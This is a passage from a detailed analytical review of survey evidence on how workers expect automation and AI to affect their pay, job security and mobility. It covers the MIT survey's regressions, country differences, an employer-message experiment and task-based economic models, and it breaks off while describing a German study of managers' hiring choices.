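Whether workers often solve complex problems predicts their expectations much better than whether they do office or physical work. The gap in pay expectations between workers who often solve complex problems and those who do not is over seven times the gap between office and physical workers. For job security, it is six times as large. The differences between office and physical workers on pay, job security and safety are all small enough to be sampling error. Routine workers who do not often solve complex problems have almost the same expectations in both job types, at −6.4 and −6.8 on pay and −5.4 and −5.6 on job security.

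Upward mobility is the exception. Physical workers score 9.5 points lower than office workers, well outside the margin of error. A little of this gap arises because more physical workers do routine work, 57 per cent against 45 per cent of office workers. But among workers who report the same mix of tasks, the gap still averages about 7 points. It is widest for routine workers, at 11.0 points for those who do not often solve problems and 11.9 for those who do. Physical workers are also somewhat less hopeful about autonomy in all four comparisons.

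The regressions also show little difference between office and physical workers on the average of the five outcomes. Once Armstrong and colleagues adjust for age, sex, trust and other characteristics, physical workers score 0.01 to 0.03 points lower on the five-point scale, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. On job security alone, physical workers are slightly more positive. In the model covering all nine countries, their odds of expecting a positive effect are about 28 per cent higher than those of office workers who are similar in other respects, including job satisfaction and how much technology they use. This is compatible with the net scores, which are not adjusted for these characteristics and subtract the people who expect harm.

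The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Blue-Collar Workers More Open to AI in Workplace, MIT Study Says* (2024) claims more than the finding behind it, which was that workers without a college degree, especially Black and Hispanic workers, were more optimistic than graduates. Education doesn't neatly separate physical from office workers, since many people without degrees work in shops, offices and hospitals. The difference between graduates and non-graduates also varies by race. On job security, white Americans without a degree score −8 and white graduates −9. Black Americans without a degree score 14, against 3 for Black graduates, and Hispanic Americans without a degree score 15, against 1 for Hispanic graduates.

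More educated workers were more positive about both AI and the latest digital technologies. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), which summarises the June 2026 poll, reports that nearly half of workers with a college degree believed AI would improve their job by helping with some tasks, compared with one in five of those with a high-school education or less. When Eurobarometer asked about the effect of the latest digital technologies on people's current jobs, 73 per cent of those who stayed in education until at least age 20 saw a positive effect, against 45 per cent of those who left by 15. The positive share was between 66 and 69 per cent in every sector except farming, forestry and fishing, where it was 47 per cent. The similarity across most sectors supports the MIT finding that the type of workplace matters little, although a sector is only a rough guide to whether a given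 job is physical.

### Differences between countries

All these figures pool nine countries with quite different outlooks. These are the national net scores from Armstrong and colleagues, ordered from the most to the least optimistic about job security:

| Country | Job security | Pay | Upward mobility | Autonomy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 48.6 | 16.8 | 43.4 | 25.4 | 48.4 |
| Spain | 19.6 | 13.2 | 37.0 | 29.6 | 36.6 |
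| Italy | 14.5 | 17.8 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 45.6 |
| Germany | 10.9 | 9.5 | 34.9 | 19.6 | 32.7 |
| France | 9.1 | 4.9 | 22.9 | 16.0 | 28.7 |
| Japan | 2.0 | 6.9 | 25.1 | 15.9 | 34.1 |
| Australia | 1.4 | 3.6 | 37.3 | 23.3 | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 0.8 | 3.2 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 29.1 |
| United States | −4.6 | −0.6 | 35.0 | 13.8 | 30.4 |

The margin of error on job security is about 7 points for a sample of 500, so the scores for Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom are not clearly different from zero. The margin for the United States is about 2 points, so the American score of −0.6 on pay is consistent with an even split between optimists and pessimists, while −4.6 on job security shows a lean towards pessimism. Americans have the lowest scores on pay, autonomy and job security, and the French have the lowest on safety and mobility.

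Other polls of Americans give similar results, allowing for differences in wording. In the 2023 preview poll, Ipsos asked people how workplace robotics and automation would affect their local community and economy, and allowed several answers. Just over half (51 per cent) chose decreased job security and 3 per cent chose increased job security, while 32 per cent chose decreased wages and 5 per cent chose increased wages. People are more evenly split about their own work. In the June 2026 poll, Ipsos found that 6 per cent of employed Americans expected AI to replace their job and another 24 per cent expected it to make the job worse, while 34 per cent expected it to improve the job and 34 per cent expected no effect.

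American opinion probably explains why some scores in the eight-group table are below zero. The other eight countries together average 13.3 on job security, about 18 points more than the United States. If that difference held within every group, routine office workers who do not often solve problems, whose pooled score is −5.4, would score about −14 in the United States and +4 elsewhere. This calculation is rough because the published table does not break the groups down by country. But it suggests that routine workers may fear for their jobs in the United States, while those in Spain or Italy may only be less hopeful than people there whose work is not routine.

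Armstrong and colleagues connect the national differences to the welfare state. France, Germany, Italy and Spain have strong safety nets and score positively on pay and job security, while Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which leave more to the market, score near zero or below. The explanation is reasonable, because losing a job does less harm where the state cushions the loss. But nine countries are very few to test it on, and the study's regressions only partly support it. After adjustment for workers' characteristics, living in a safety-net country makes no significant difference to the overall outlook or to the outlook on job security, while living in a market-oriented country is associated with a slightly worse outlook on both.

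They also expected workers in the market-oriented countries to be more positive about mobility and physical comfort, and they list this hypothesis as supported, but the country scores support at most half of it. On mobility, the three market-oriented countries average 35.5 and the four safety-net countries 32.7, a small difference due entirely to France. On safety and comfort, the safety-net countries score higher, averaging 35.9 against 30.6, with Italy far ahead.

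Poland does not fit either group. Its job security score of 48.6 is far above the next highest, Spain's 19.6. Polish workers are as optimistic about job security as they are about safety, while workers in every other country are 17 to 35 points more optimistic about safety.

Other surveys find Poles calm about automation but much less enthusiastic than this. Polskie Radio, the public broadcaster, reported on a survey by the accountancy firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne that included 1,082 people in Poland. Of the Polish workers, 31 per cent worried that AI would replace them entirely, compared with 40 per cent across the 47 countries surveyed. According to WBJ's *Poles Indifferent to AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2025), the payroll company ADP found that 7 per cent of Polish workers feared losing their job to AI and only 9 per cent expected it to support their work. Such indifference should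 produce a net score near zero. *AI on Polish Labour Market* (2024) reports that 25.8 per cent of Poles expected AI to have a positive effect on the number of jobs and 33.4 per cent a negative one.

Eurobarometer also shows no sign that Poles are unusually optimistic about employment. People in Denmark, the Netherlands and Germany were the least likely to agree that robots and AI would destroy more jobs than they create. Meanwhile, the share of Poles who thought digital technologies were good for the economy had fallen by 20 points since 2017, the largest drop in the European Union.

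None of these surveys included the MIT question, so they cannot prove the Polish score wrong. But a mistranslated question or a coding error would be a more likely explanation than at least half of Polish workers believing that robots will make their jobs more secure. Leaving Poland out lowers the MIT survey's overall job security score from 3.5 to 0.9, but it should affect the comparison between groups of workers much less. Polish respondents have an ordinary mix of jobs, with 47 per cent often doing routine work, 25 per cent often solving complex problems and 78 per cent working in office jobs. They therefore probably raise the job security scores of all eight groups by similar amounts.

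## Whether problem-solving itself explains the optimism

In the MIT survey, workers who often solve complex problems are more hopeful about automation than other workers on almost every outcome. But other differences between the two groups could also make problem-solvers more hopeful. Among the Americans surveyed, about 35 per cent of graduates often solve complex problems, compared with about 24 per cent of people without a degree. Problem-solvers may also earn more, like their jobs better or work for better employers. Armstrong and colleagues used regression models to separate these influences, estimating how far problem-solvers' expectations differ from those of workers who match them on every other factor in the model.

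### The estimate shrinks as the models grow

The main models predict the average of a worker's ratings of the five outcomes. The smallest compares Americans of the same age, sex, education, household income, full-time status and trust in other people. It includes routine work and physical jobs as well as problem-solving. A larger model adds job satisfaction, whether workers feel that their employer values them, how often they use advanced technology at work, and whether they are early adopters or "champions" who advocate new technology to colleagues. The largest adds what the employer invests in, such as bonuses or training, and what the worker thinks makes a good job. Armstrong and colleagues then ran the largest model on all nine countries, leaving out income and also education, which each country records differently.

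| Workers and controls | Number of workers | Problem-solving | Routine work | Physical job | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, background only | 4,951 | 0.21 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 4% |
| US, plus attitudes to job and technology | 4,880 | 0.08 | −0.03 | −0.02 | 15% |
| US, plus employer's investments and worker's priorities | 4,834 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 16% |
| Nine countries, without education and income | 8,869 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 17% |

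(The paper's summary of its hypotheses refers readers to the eight-group table for these results, but they are in the regression table after it.)

A difference of 0.21 in the average of five ratings is equivalent to each problem-solver rating one of the five outcomes about a point higher than a comparable worker does. A difference of 0.05 is equivalent to only one problem-solver in four doing so. The 0.05 is barely distinguishable from zero in the largest American model, but the nine-country sample is big enough to make the same figure fairly certain. In both models, being a champion of new technology is associated with a difference of 0.21, about four times the difference for problem-solving.

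Routine work is associated with slightly lower expectations of automation in the United States, but with no difference across the nine countries. Tasks and background together account for only 4 per cent of the variation in American opinion. Two Americans with the same age, schooling, income and mix of tasks therefore disagree about automation almost as much as two picked at random.

### Job security on its own

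Armstrong and colleagues also used a logit model to estimate the chance that a worker expects automation to improve job security. In this model, a coefficient of $b$ multiplies the odds (the share of people who expect an improvement divided by the share who do not) by $e^b$. The table gives each coefficient with its multiplier in brackets.

| Workers and controls | Problem-solving | Routine work | Physical job |
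|---|---|---|---|
| US, background only | 0.65 (1.92) | 0.02 (1.02) | 0.17 (1.19) |
| US, plus attitudes to job and technology | 0.36 (1.43) | 0.11 (1.12) | 0.18 (1.20) |
| US, plus employer's investments and worker's priorities | 0.27 (1.31) | 0.07 (1.07) | 0.18 (1.20) |
| Nine countries, without education and income | 0.14 (1.15) | 0.19 (1.21) | 0.25 (1.28) |

For a worker who would otherwise have a 30 per cent chance of expecting an improvement, frequent problem-solving is associated with a 45 per cent chance in the smallest American model and a 36 per cent chance in the largest. In the nine-country model the figure is only 33 per cent, slightly lower than for routine work (34 per cent) or a physical job (35 per cent).

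Routine workers across the nine countries are more likely than comparable workers to expect better job security, but their net score is lower. This is partly because the logit model groups neutral and negative answers together, while the net score subtracts the negative ones. Routine workers may be more divided. In the smallest American model, they are as likely as other workers to expect an improvement, so a lower net score would have to come from a larger share expecting harm.

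The nine-country models also have no separate term for each country, only one for whether its economy is market-oriented or has a strong safety net. Differences between countries, such as Poland's odd score on job security, can therefore distort the estimates for tasks. The American models avoid this problem, and in them problem-solving is clearly the strongest of the three job characteristics.

### Which controls belong in the comparison

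Adding controls reduced the estimate for problem-solving by about three-quarters, from 0.21 to 0.05. Whether this was a correction or a mistake depends on what causes what. If well-run companies give people both interesting problems and good reasons to trust management, then some of the 0.21 is due to the company, and a model should adjust for how employees feel about their employer. But if an engineer likes her job because she spends the day on hard problems, and people who like their jobs expect good things from new machines, then comparing her with an equally satisfied colleague who solves few problems would remove part of the effect of problem-solving.

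Job satisfaction may even result from what workers expect from automation. Schwabe and Castellacci (2020), in *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, combined Norwegian survey data from 2016 to 2019 with records of where firms had introduced industrial robots. They used the spread of robots across regions and industries to isolate the part of workers' fear of replacement that robots had caused, so that general pessimism would not drive the result. This fear lowered workers' satisfaction with their current jobs. If the same happens in the MIT sample, satisfaction partly measures the opinion the models are meant to explain, which makes it a poor control.

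The champion variable has this problem even more. Workers count as champions if they agree that they strongly advocate the use of technology in their workplace. Armstrong and colleagues included the variable partly to check whether advocates and optimists are "largely the same group", and they concluded that the link is strong, so adjusting for it comes close to adjusting for optimism itself.

These arguments favour the larger estimate. So does the roughness of the measure, because workers who misjudge how often they solve complex problems make the difference between the two groups look smaller. But the smallest model leaves out variables that plausibly belong in it, most obviously rank.

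Seniority could also explain the optimism, since senior staff get the hard problems, have more say over which machines their employer buys, and have less reason to fear job cuts. Neither the smallest nor the largest model includes job level or years of service. Age is a weak substitute, and income is measured for the whole household, so a trainee with a well-paid spouse looks senior. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a study of managers' hiring expectations, suggests that seniority protects people. Firms with AI tools expect to hire fewer experienced workers over the next two years, but they expect a significantly larger cut in entry-level hiring. Managers also see standardised tasks as more suitable for AI and expect complex ones to keep more human judgement.

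It is hard to tell from workers' answers whether tasks or rank explains their optimism, because someone who reports complex problem-solving may be describing the tasks or the position that comes with them. The best evidence that tasks matter apart from rank is that, in the MIT scores, problem-solving makes the most difference to job security among people whose work is also routine. Few directors would describe their work as both routine and complex, though a senior technician might.

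### People who give high answers to everything

People who choose high answers regardless of the question would count as frequent problem-solvers and would also rate automation highly. Many of the controls use the same answer format, which may be another reason the estimate falls when they are added to the model.

A habit of ticking high boxes may inflate the estimate for problem-solving, but it can't be the whole explanation, because other high answers in the same models go with less optimism. Workers who very often troubleshoot technology are less optimistic than others by 0.07 to 0.08 points in the larger American models. In the nine-country model, workers whose employers frequently give them more control over their work have about 17 per cent lower odds of expecting better job security.

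A general sense of security could have a similar effect even if the answers are accurate. Coupé (2018), in *Robots, Job Characteristics and Job Insecurity*, analysed a Pew survey and found that people who fear losing their job to robots typically also fear losing it for other reasons. More respondents feared losing their job to other people than to robots. Many of the job characteristics associated with fear of robots were also associated with the other fears, and Coupé found only limited evidence that people in jobs with "robot-proof" characteristics felt more secure. Problem-solvers may therefore feel safe from robots mainly because they feel safe in general. The largest MIT models partly account for this because they adjust for job satisfaction, using an index that includes satisfaction with job security, but the 0.21 estimate comes from the smallest model, which does not make this adjustment.

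### The missing interaction

None of these models lets the effect of problem-solving differ between routine workers and others, as the net scores suggest it does. That would take one more term:

$$E = a + bR + cP + d\,RP$$

Here $E$ is a worker's expectation, $R$ is 1 for workers who often do routine tasks and 0 for others, and $P$ is 1 for frequent problem-solvers and 0 for others. Frequent problem-solving is associated with a difference in $E$ of $c$ among workers with less routine jobs and $c+d$ among routine workers. Because routine work and problem-solving are almost unrelated in the MIT sample, a model without $d$ gives a single estimate of this difference, about $c+rd$, where $r$ is the share of workers whose jobs are routine.

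For pay in office jobs, the net scores to one decimal place give a $c$ of 8.3 points (13.6 minus 5.3) and a $d$ of 23.0 (31.3 minus 8.3). Since 45 per cent of the office workers have routine jobs, the single estimate would be about 19 points. That is more than twice problem-solvers' advantage among less routine workers, but well below their 31-point advantage among routine workers. The estimate would also be higher in a sample with more routine workers, even if nobody's expectations had changed.

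The figures of 0.21 and 0.05 from the published models are reasonable averages for the people in the sample, but they don't show whether problem-solving changes how a routine worker sees automation. The net scores are better for that purpose, though they have no controls. Adjusting for satisfaction and attitudes to technology could shrink the interaction as much as it shrank the average effect, and the paper has no model that tests this.

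### The odd result on education

Armstrong and colleagues report that more educated workers are, if anything, less hopeful, although most researchers expected the opposite. Their American models measure education in four levels (less than high school, high school, some college, and a bachelor's degree or more). Each step up is associated with a change in the average of the five outcomes of −0.01 in the smallest model, which is indistinguishable from zero, and of −0.05 and −0.04 in the larger ones. Each step is also associated with lower odds of expecting job security to improve, by 17 per cent in the smallest model and 25 per cent in the others.

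The result depends on how education is coded, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. When Armstrong and colleagues compared graduates with everyone else, the association was weak or not statistically significant. A four-step scale assumes that every step matters equally. If attitudes decline across the four steps but hardly differ between graduates and the rest, most of the decline is probably among people without degrees, for instance between those who never finished high school and those with some college. Yet the paper's table of hypotheses lists the graduate comparison as the measure for the hypothesis that educated workers are more favourable, and marks that hypothesis as rejected. The abstract says that education goes with more negative attitudes "in some cases", but the MIT web page presenting the work omits that qualification.

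Armstrong and colleagues write that their models included race, but the published regression tables have no such variable. Black and Hispanic workers are the most optimistic Americans in the survey, and they make up 28 per cent of the workers without degrees and 15 per cent of the graduates. In a model without race, some of their optimism would appear as an effect of not having a degree.

Before any adjustment, graduates are mostly more hopeful than workers without degrees. Averaged over the five outcomes, white graduates have a net score of 15.4 and white workers without a degree 8.6, largely because of upward mobility, where the scores are 43 and 24. Black graduates also score higher than Black workers without degrees, but Hispanic graduates score lower than their non-graduate counterparts. Only on job security do graduates score lower in every group. Graduates look gloomier in the larger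 models partly because these compare them with non-graduates who are equally keen on new technology, and such non-graduates are less common. Most white, Black and Hispanic graduates call themselves champions of new technology, compared with 39 per cent of white and 33 per cent of Black workers without a degree.

Better-educated Americans therefore seem more optimistic about automation's effect on their careers but less optimistic about its effect on their job security, which is a sensible combination. Education also matters for the problem-solving estimate, because graduates solve complex problems more often, so an error in the education coefficient affects the problem-solving coefficient and vice versa.

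### An experiment with three message boards

Comparisons between existing workers can't establish cause and effect, so Armstrong and colleagues added an experiment to the survey. They asked workers to imagine that their employer was about to introduce a new technology, called Alpha in the paper. The employer said it would transform their jobs and help them do their core work "faster and more reliably". Workers then read a staff message board where four employees gave their reactions. One feared job cuts, another hoped the company would grow and hire, a third doubted that management understood the job, and the fourth would welcome a machine that did only the 20 per cent of the work they hated.

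Chance decided which of three versions each worker saw, with about 3,000 workers in each group. The employees' comments were identical, and only the employer's plans and its closing reply differed:

- In the control version, the employer had already made a plan and promised more details shortly.
- In the input version, the employer asked for feedback, and managers would collect it from each worker individually and build it into the plan.
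- In the bonus version, workers who used the technology to become more efficient would be eligible for a higher bonus.

Workers then rated how Alpha would affect their own jobs. The control group's average rating was 3.20 on the five-point scale. The promise of a bonus raised the average by 0.05, a small but statistically significant effect. The average was 0.03 lower among workers promised input, the opposite of the expected direction. That difference was indistinguishable from zero without controls and borderline significant with them.

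The bonus also raised workers' expectations of job security, which the employer's message had not mentioned. About 27 per cent of the control group expected Alpha to make their jobs more secure, and the bonus raised this to about 30 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that workers may take a bonus as a sign that the company is healthy and willing to invest in its staff. The bonus may also ease doubts about who gains from new technology, which are common among American workers. In an Ipsos poll described in Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 51 per cent thought that widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives.

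We can conclude little from the input message's lack of effect about what giving workers a real voice would do. Armstrong and colleagues point out that reading one promise of consultation is a weak treatment. The message also described managers collecting comments from individual workers, whereas the research that led Armstrong's team to expect an effect is largely about unions and other representatives who bargain over how a company uses its machines.

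Problem-solving did not predict what workers expected from Alpha. With the full set of controls, frequent problem-solvers rated it 0.003 points lower than comparable workers in the combined control and input sample, and 0.02 points lower in the combined control and bonus sample. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, and the two estimates are not independent because both samples include the control group. By contrast, routine workers' odds of expecting better job security from Alpha were 25 per cent higher in the first sample and 15 per cent higher in the second.

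Problem-solvers did not rate the five additional items in the Alpha scenario higher than other workers did. This counts against the idea that problem-solving makes people welcome automation in general, and against the idea that problem-solvers give high ratings to everything. The wording of the scenario may matter. Alpha speeds up a worker's *core* work, which is the part that people who solve problems all day would least like to hand over. Problem-solvers may be hopeful about the technologies they picture when a survey mentions automation, but neutral about one that sounds aimed at them. The experiment can't confirm this, because Armstrong and colleagues varied the employer's promises and not the tasks that Alpha would take over.

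### Surveys with other measures of tasks and skill

Dodel and Mesch (2020), in *Perceptions about the impact of automation in the workplace*, came closest to studying the MIT question in a different sample. They analysed a 2017 Pew survey of Americans that recorded the tasks in people's jobs. Workers with managerial or data-analysis tasks were more positive about what technology did for their careers, and those with manual or physical tasks were more negative. People who were younger, better paid, better educated and almost constantly online were also more positive.

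The result for managerial and analytical work agrees with the MIT finding on problem-solving, although "managerial" again raises the difficulty about rank. The result for manual work conflicts with the MIT survey, in which physical workers have about the same overall outlook as office workers and are more optimistic about job security. Dodel and Mesch looked at the tasks people do, whereas the MIT survey classified jobs as physical by occupation. The two studies also covered different technologies. Dodel and Mesch very probably used the survey of 4,135 American adults that Pew Research Center (2017) conducted in May of that year, which asked workers about tools they already knew. In Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life*, 90 per cent of graduates but 45 per cent of workers with a high-school education or less said word processors and spreadsheets had a positive effect on their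 careers. Among all workers, 27 per cent said the same of industrial robots, and 58 per cent had noticed little effect from them. Office workers will naturally answer more positively when a question covers office software.

Pew also found that 6 per cent of American adults had at some point lost a job, pay or hours because an employer automated their work. Of the workers in this group, 46 per cent thought technology had reduced their chances of advancement, compared with 11 per cent of other workers. No task variable in the MIT survey showed as large a difference. The MIT survey did find that frequent users of advanced technology are more optimistic, but this is consistent with Pew's finding, since those who use a new machine every day are mostly workers who kept their jobs when it arrived.

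Rodriguez-Bustelo, Batista-Foguet and Serlavós (2020), in *Debating the Future of Work*, surveyed 1,559 workers in Spain in 2018 and early 2019. They measured fear of automation and perceived opportunity separately, and built a scale of how complex each person's work was. Work that was one standard deviation more complex went with 0.116 standard deviations less fear and 0.246 standard deviations more perceived opportunity. On the same scale, the MIT estimate for problem-solving is about 0.12 in the smallest American model and 0.03 in the largest, so the Spanish figures support an effect at least as large as the one in the smallest model.

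The Spanish sample is not representative, because the researchers recruited workers through a staffing company and a trade union, and about 60 per cent had a degree. But it shows part of the same puzzle about education, since better-educated workers were less afraid of automation (−0.134) and also saw slightly less opportunity in it (−0.087). Fear and perceived opportunity were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08), so a worker can easily have both or neither.

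The largest of these surveys has no information on tasks. *Automation, Skills and the Future of Work* (Mulas-Granados, Varghese and colleagues, 2019), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses a survey of 11,000 workers in 11 countries that the Boston Consulting Group ran in May 2018. The survey excluded people with master's degrees or bachelor's degrees from top universities, to focus on middle-skilled and lower-paid workers. Of the 7,689 people in the analysis, 41 per cent expected new technology at work to affect their own future positively and 26 per cent negatively.

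In this sample, more educated people tended to be more optimistic. Compared with people who had at most finished middle school, the odds of a more favourable view were 1.20 times as high for those with vocational training, 1.31 times for high-school graduates and 1.65 times for people with two or three years of college. The paper wrongly gives the last figure as the step from high school to college, which is 1.65 divided by 1.31, or about 1.26. It makes the same mistake with income, where the odds for the top fifth of earners are about 30 per cent higher than for the bottom fifth, not the next fifth down. After adjustment for country, industry, job happiness and how often people had changed jobs, the step from high school to college falls to about 1.14.

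The contrast with the MIT result is smaller than it looks. Mulas-Granados and colleagues asked one broad question about a worker's future, and the MIT survey also shows most American graduates ahead when the scores cover all five outcomes. Their education variable may also stand in for problem-solving, which they could not measure, while the MIT models estimate education and problem-solving separately within the same model. Happiness at work matters in both surveys. The odds of a more favourable view were about 1.55 times as high for people who were happy with their employment situation as for people who were unhappy, a larger difference than between middle school and college in the same model.

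Mulas-Granados and colleagues also tested whether strong legal protection against dismissal makes workers more hopeful, which would support the MIT explanation of national differences. They write that the odds of being hopeful rise by nearly 60 per cent between no protection and the maximum. But the coefficient in their table is negative, which would mean a fall of nearly 40 per cent. Either the text or the table must be wrong, so the paper can't count as evidence for either side.

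When workers rate particular tasks instead of their jobs as a whole, task content still accounts for little of the disagreement. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), American workers rated how much they wanted AI to automate tasks from their own occupations. Differences between tasks accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings, and the rest came from differences between raters and from noise. That is about as low as the 4 per cent that tasks and background explain in the smallest MIT model, although wanting automation is not the same as expecting good results from it.

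Complex work can also come with worry. In a discussion paper published by the labour-economics institute IZA, Seamus McGuinness and coauthors studied workers whose skills new technology had made obsolete. These workers were mostly higher-skilled. Their jobs became more complex afterwards, as one would hope if machines take the simpler tasks, but they also felt less secure than other workers.

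## Why routine work combined with problem-solving could look safer

In the MIT survey, routine workers who often solve complex problems are the most hopeful about pay and job security, while routine workers who seldom do so are the least hopeful. The combination could look safer than routine work alone for several reasons. Machines may take over the dull tasks and leave the interesting ones. The remaining work may become more valuable, and so better paid. Or employers may prefer to keep staff who can handle what a machine can't.

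### Relief from routine hours

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that workers who have both routine tasks and problems to solve may expect technology to help with the routine part and free up time for the rest. They add that the same workers might resist the technology if they had no problem-solving to do.

They describe something like this at a cutting tool manufacturer in New Hampshire, which has installed robots and advanced machines throughout its factories. The machines speed up the work and free workers to solve problems on the factory floor. Operators can also move into process support and manufacturing process jobs, which require more skill and pay more. Sam Sayer, who worked in factories for years before he saw a robot, now teaches his colleagues to use them.

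An aerospace manufacturer in Ohio had similar ambitions, but its workers did not welcome the robot. The company hired an integrator, a specialist in installing robots, to train the robot, and gave it a name so that workers would accept it as a "teammate". Some workers thought it threatened the core of their jobs as machine operators. Others saw little use in it because it often stopped and they could load and unload parts faster themselves.

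Relief could explain both reactions, but the better career ladder could also explain the one in New Hampshire, and the robot's poor performance could explain the one in Ohio. Armstrong and colleagues do not report how much problem-solving either group of workers did before the machines arrived.

Two invented jobs at a parts supplier show how relief from routine work would change a working week. A coordinator spends 24 of her 40 hours entering orders and 16 working out why deliveries went wrong, while an order clerk spends all 40 entering orders. The company then buys software that halves the time it takes to enter an order.

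| | Order entry before | Order entry after | Problem-solving before | Hours freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 24 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Order clerk | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If late deliveries are piling up, the coordinator can spend her 12 free hours on them, which raises her problem-solving from 16 hours a week to 28. The clerk has 20 free hours and no work to fill them unless orders double or the company finds the clerk other work.

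But suppose there is no backlog. Ten coordinators' work used to take 400 hours a week and now takes 280, so seven people can do it. Ten clerks' work now takes five people. If delivery problems grow in line with orders, the company needs 43 per cent more orders to keep all ten coordinators busy and 100 per cent more to keep all ten clerks busy. Having problems to solve makes a job safer in this example, but three of the ten coordinators' jobs still depend on the business growing.

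Relief from routine work explains why, in the MIT survey, problem-solving makes far more difference to the job security scores of routine office workers than to those of other office workers, because only people who do routine work can hand it over to a machine. It explains less well which outcomes people are hopeful about. Relief changes what the working day is like, and workers may welcome that without expecting higher pay, so it should show up most clearly in autonomy and upward mobility. Yet the extra optimism of routine problem-solvers is mainly about pay and job security, and they are no more hopeful about upward mobility than other problem-solvers.

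### What the remaining work is worth

For pay to rise, the remaining work must become more valuable. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that this depends on whether machines take the easier or the harder tasks in a job. Task-based models usually assign each task separately, but Autor and Thompson assume that tasks come in bundles that employers cannot easily split. For example, most professionals file their own travel receipts because only the traveller knows why each expense was necessary.

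Their model places every task that needs training on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how much expertise it takes. Workers are spread evenly along the same scale, and each can do any task at or below their own position but none above it. In the model, anyone can also do generic tasks, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, and machines never take these over.

An occupation combines some generic tasks with all the expert tasks up to its hardest one, at position $\varphi$. A worker must do every task that machines don't do, and produces nothing if even one of them is too hard. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

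Machines start with the easiest expert tasks and work upwards. If $I$ marks how far they have got, a worker who divides her time evenly over the remaining tasks spends this share of it on each:

$$\frac{1}{\varphi+\theta(1-\varphi)-\min(\varphi,I)}$$

The first term in the denominator counts the occupation's expert tasks, the second counts its generic tasks, and the third counts the tasks that machines already do. The constant $\theta$, which is greater than one, sets how many generic tasks occupations contain. Occupations with harder top tasks have fewer generic ones.

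A rise in $I$ has the displacement and productivity effects of the older models. Autor and Thompson add that workers no longer need the expertise for the automated tasks. If that expertise had kept other people out of the occupation, they can now enter.

Suppose $\theta$ is 2 and machines advance from 0.3 to 0.5 on the scale. The table compares an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.8 with one whose hardest task is at 0.4.

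| | Hardest task at 0.8 | Hardest task at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who can do the job before | 20% | 60% |
| Workers who can do the job after | 20% | 100% |
| Change in time on each remaining task | +29% | +8% |
| Pay, according to the model | Rises | Falls to the level of other jobs that anyone can do |

Machines now do more of the easy work in the harder occupation, and the people who do the rest get more done. In the easier occupation, machines now do the last task that required any training, so newcomers compete with the people already there.

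Autor and Thompson also expect the harder occupation to employ relatively fewer people, because its rising expertise requirements leave fewer workers qualified. The example suggests that this step is less secure than the one about pay. The hardest task decides who can enter, so removing easier tasks doesn't change who qualifies, which is 20 per cent of workers both before and after. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the occupation could also plausibly shrink because each person gets through more work and customers need only so much of it, which is how three of the ten coordinator jobs at the parts supplier would be lost. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand for an occupation's output responds strongly to its price.

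Their main illustration is a pair of occupations that both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Computers took over much of what accounting clerks did, such as recording transactions, and left them with problems and decisions that need specialised knowledge. Computers also took over inventory clerks' more demanding tasks, such as compiling inventories and working out prices, and left them with counting, stocking and weighing. Autor and Thompson estimate that the two occupations then changed as follows:

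| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by almost a third. Inventory clerks nearly tripled in number while their pay fell by 13 per cent. Thompson gives a more familiar example in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Taxi drivers used to need detailed knowledge of local streets, but satellite navigation made this unnecessary, which led to more drivers and lower pay.

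Many other things affected clerks and taxi drivers in those years, so a comparison of 303 American occupations is better evidence. Autor and Thompson matched tasks in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in O\*NET in 2018 to find which ones each occupation had lost or gained. They scored a task's expertise by its vocabulary, counting words as expert if they are rare in ordinary writing and belong to a particular field. Relative to others, occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to gain pay and lose jobs, while those that lost expert tasks tended to lose pay and gain jobs. Apart from these changes in expertise, occupations whose number of tasks fell also lost jobs, but their pay did not fall. Vocabulary is a rough guide to difficulty, since some hard tasks have plain descriptions, but the scores predict how well occupations pay.

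This theory fits the MIT scores for pay. Office workers who often do both kinds of work resemble the accounting clerks, and they are much more hopeful about pay than routine workers who seldom solve problems. Workers who solve problems but do little routine work have fewer easy tasks for a machine to remove, and they are less hopeful than those who do both. (Solving problems often is not the same as having scarce expertise, though, and the MIT survey did not measure expertise.)

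Job security is harder to explain with this theory. If routine problem-solvers are like accounting clerks, they should expect their occupation to shrink, yet they are the most confident of keeping their jobs. This may be because workers rated their own job and not the size of their occupation. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 to 1.11 million over 38 years, or about 1 per cent a year, and retirements and resignations could probably cover that without dismissals. An inventory clerk in a growing occupation may feel less secure, because almost anyone could take over the work. But if workers can feel secure in both growing and shrinking occupations, the theory is little help in predicting how secure they expect their jobs to be.

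### What employers intend

Workers may also be right to think that managers treat complex work differently. Vincent Rost and Fabian Stephany tested this in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, a preregistered experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. They ran it from June to August 2026 as part of a regular business survey of manufacturing and the information economy, which includes media, software and consulting firms. About 12 per cent of the firms they contacted took part.

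Every manager imagined that the firm had a long-term need for more capacity in tasks that entry-level employees typically do. Each then read one of two randomly assigned descriptions of those tasks. In one, the tasks were standardised and clearly structured, such as data maintenance and recurring customer enquiries. In the other, they required professional judgement, contextual knowledge and independent problem-solving, such as preparing individual recommendations. Managers then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring an additional entry-level employee.

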